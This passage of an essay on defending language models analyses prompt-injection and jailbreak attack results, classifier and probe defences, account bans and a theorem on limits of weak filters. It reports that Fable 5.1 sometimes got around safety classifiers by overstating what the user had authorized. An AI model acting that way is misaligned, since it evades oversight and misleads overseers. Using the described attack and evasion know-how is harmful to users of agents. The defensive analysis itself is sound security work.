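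Attackers who adapt do far better. For the coding test in which Opus 4.8 caused the trouble, Gray Swan trained its attacking program on the same 40 scenarios it would face and gave it 200 tries at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.9% of tries succeeded. Anthropic then switched on its injection probes, which inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them, and the rate fell to 12.8%. But the number of scenarios the attacker beat at least once fell only from 38 to 36. With Opus 5, the probes cut the success rate from 90.9% to 18.2%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

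Anthropic rightly calls this test highly permissive, since a real attacker rarely gets to train on the exact target. Still, the two ways of counting explain much of the disagreement about filters. The share of tries that succeed, which the probes cut by more than three-quarters, is the relevant measure for an operator who fears a careless attacker sending one hostile email to thousands of people. If the operator instead fears a patient attacker with one valuable target, the count by scenario is more relevant, and it hardly changed.

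Willison (2026) discussed a case in which all 6,000 attempted injections had failed. If future attempts resembled those, the true success rate would probably be below one in 2,000. He objects that they might not, because someone with a more sophisticated approach could still get through. He still advises against production systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage. This rule is narrower than rejecting every 99% defence, and easier to accept, because a mistake in a summary can be corrected while a bank transfer to a stranger may be impossible to reverse.

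### A deputy that stays confused

David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. He has met many security professionals who know web applications well and assume that prompt injection works the same way. They may expect someone to invent an equivalent of the parameterized query. A database separates instructions, which the engine carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. A language model only predicts the next token, so designers have no such boundary to enforce, and he concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

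Engineers can sometimes add a boundary between instructions and data to a system that lacks one. Computer memory holds only numbers, but later hardware could mark some of it as data and prevent the processor from running it. David C cites memory tagging as an example of a proper fix. A processor can't override such a mark, but a language model can, because it only learns to treat marked text differently, as ASIDE's rotated embeddings show. Researchers may yet find a mark that a model can't override, but no published method provides one.

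He prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could fix his confused compiler because its programmers decided in advance which capability it would use for which file. An agent with the user's permissions chooses how to use them while it runs, and a stranger's text in its input can influence that choice.

David C therefore tells designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can, and to limit the damage with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. He distrusts any product that claims to "stop" injection, and suggests that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what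 the company would let that stranger do.

The rule is close to one that Narisetty and colleagues trace to Biba's 1977 work on computer integrity, under which a program that has read untrusted data may no longer authorize trusted actions. It is safe but too strict for many jobs, since an assistant that follows it can't add a stranger's invitation to the user's calendar without asking first.

The comparison with SQL injection therefore helps explain why prompt injection happens but misleads about how to fix it. David C also draws on the history, pointing out that companies built SQL into websites for years before they dealt with injection. He fears a similar wave of breaches if they now build language models into everything without planning for prompt injection.

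### The case for classifiers

Defenders of classifiers can accept nearly all of this. Their best argument is about harmful requests, where nobody has a structural fix and an imperfect filter can still be useful.

A classifier on the provider's servers can recognize wording that no list contains, and the provider can improve it quickly and substantially. Anthropic tested two generations of safeguards for its browser extension against an automated attacker that had a hundred tries in each setting. According to Anthropic, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original ones and 1.4% with the improved ones. The original safeguards barely helped that model, and the company could replace them without asking anyone to rewrite a website. Anthropic says the attacker combines techniques already known to work, so the 1.4% doesn't cover new ones.

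Account bans change the arithmetic of repeated tries. Suppose a jailbreak attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each failed attempt gets the account banned with probability *d*. The chance of succeeding before a ban is:

`s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × d)`

In an invented example, a filter stops 99% of attempts, and the company catches one in ten of the failures and bans the account. An attacker who keeps trying has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the account is banned. Without bans, a hundred tries would give a 63% chance. The attacker can open more accounts, but would need about eleven on average, and each costs money and leaves traces. A company that banned people after one flagged message would lose many innocent customers, but even occasional bans make repeated attempts more expensive.

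Account bans do much less against prompt injection. When an attempt to hijack an agent through a hostile web page fails, it appears in the account of the innocent person who opened the page. The company can block the page, but it may not know who wrote it.

Stopping a would-be weapon maker also requires less of a classifier than stopping a thief, because one successful injection can empty an account, whereas one forbidden answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. The AI Security Institute's expert needed seven hours to break the better-guarded model. That delay won't stop a government laboratory, but it may well stop an angry amateur, particularly if disguising the questions also makes the answers worse.

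That delay ends once someone shares a working jailbreak, and users of downloadable models can avoid the classifier. A single answer is also occasionally enough, for instance when a skilled chemist is missing only one step.

For injection, the best results come from using classifiers in two places. Anthropic's auto mode combines the probes that inspect incoming text with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. An attacker has to get past both, and the second examines the proposed action, which is harder to disguise than a sentence on a web page. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, and The Decoder reports the same result for Opus 5 in 129. The Fable 5.1 test replayed attacks developed against an older model, so nobody was adapting them to auto mode. The coding test did use an adaptive attacker, but Anthropic reports its results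 only for the probes, not for the probes and the second classifier together.

A language model can also work around a filter itself, which Chrome's JavaScript engine could not do with the XSS Auditor. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic found rare cases of Fable 5.1 working around the safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

### What a weaker filter can't do

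Prompt filters usually have to use much less computation than the models they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limits what such filters can guarantee. For any program that generates a wide variety of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a second program, about as fast as the first, whose prompts make that model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from the harmless ones, so it must either let the harmful prompts through or block the harmless ones as well.

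The proof needs three assumptions. The filter must have significantly less computing time than the model. The filter may send the model test prompts during training, but it doesn't have full access to the model's internals when in use. Finally, time-lock puzzles must exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but that take a long, predictable time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers generally believe such puzzles exist.

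The result resembles an older point from language-theoretic security, that a weak machine can't check a language that requires a stronger machine. Davies has found a less extreme version in practice, where a capable model may understand text that a weaker monitor can't.

Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists, not that any company has built one. They concede that the model may behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have mattered before. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. That is a fair warning, but one example can't show how often this happens. The theorem rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks a good filter would miss on Claude or Gemini.

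Two of the assumptions also leave room for better designs. A filter as powerful as the model could still be useful, although Ball and colleagues argue that it would be pointless because one could simply use the filter in the model's place. Judging a page is a different task from acting on it, and in Perplexity's tests, models asked to check a page usually flagged the injections they had followed while working. A company could pay to run a second copy of its model as a filter, although an attacker could then try to mislead the copy too. Anthropic's probes avoid the restriction on access because they read the model's activations after it has interpreted the prompt.

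Checking the reply also avoids the theorem on prompts, but Ball and colleagues prove a limit there too. For every model, there is another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful replies from the first one's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This matters only when harm is hard to judge from the text. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company drop clients with certain characteristics. A legible recipe for a nerve agent is much easier to recognize, and they accept that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to determine.

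The results apply most directly to a company that sells a lightweight filter for someone else's model and can't inspect that model. A developer that screens prompts to its own model, reads the model's activations and checks its replies has more information to use, but it also has no proof that its filter is complete.
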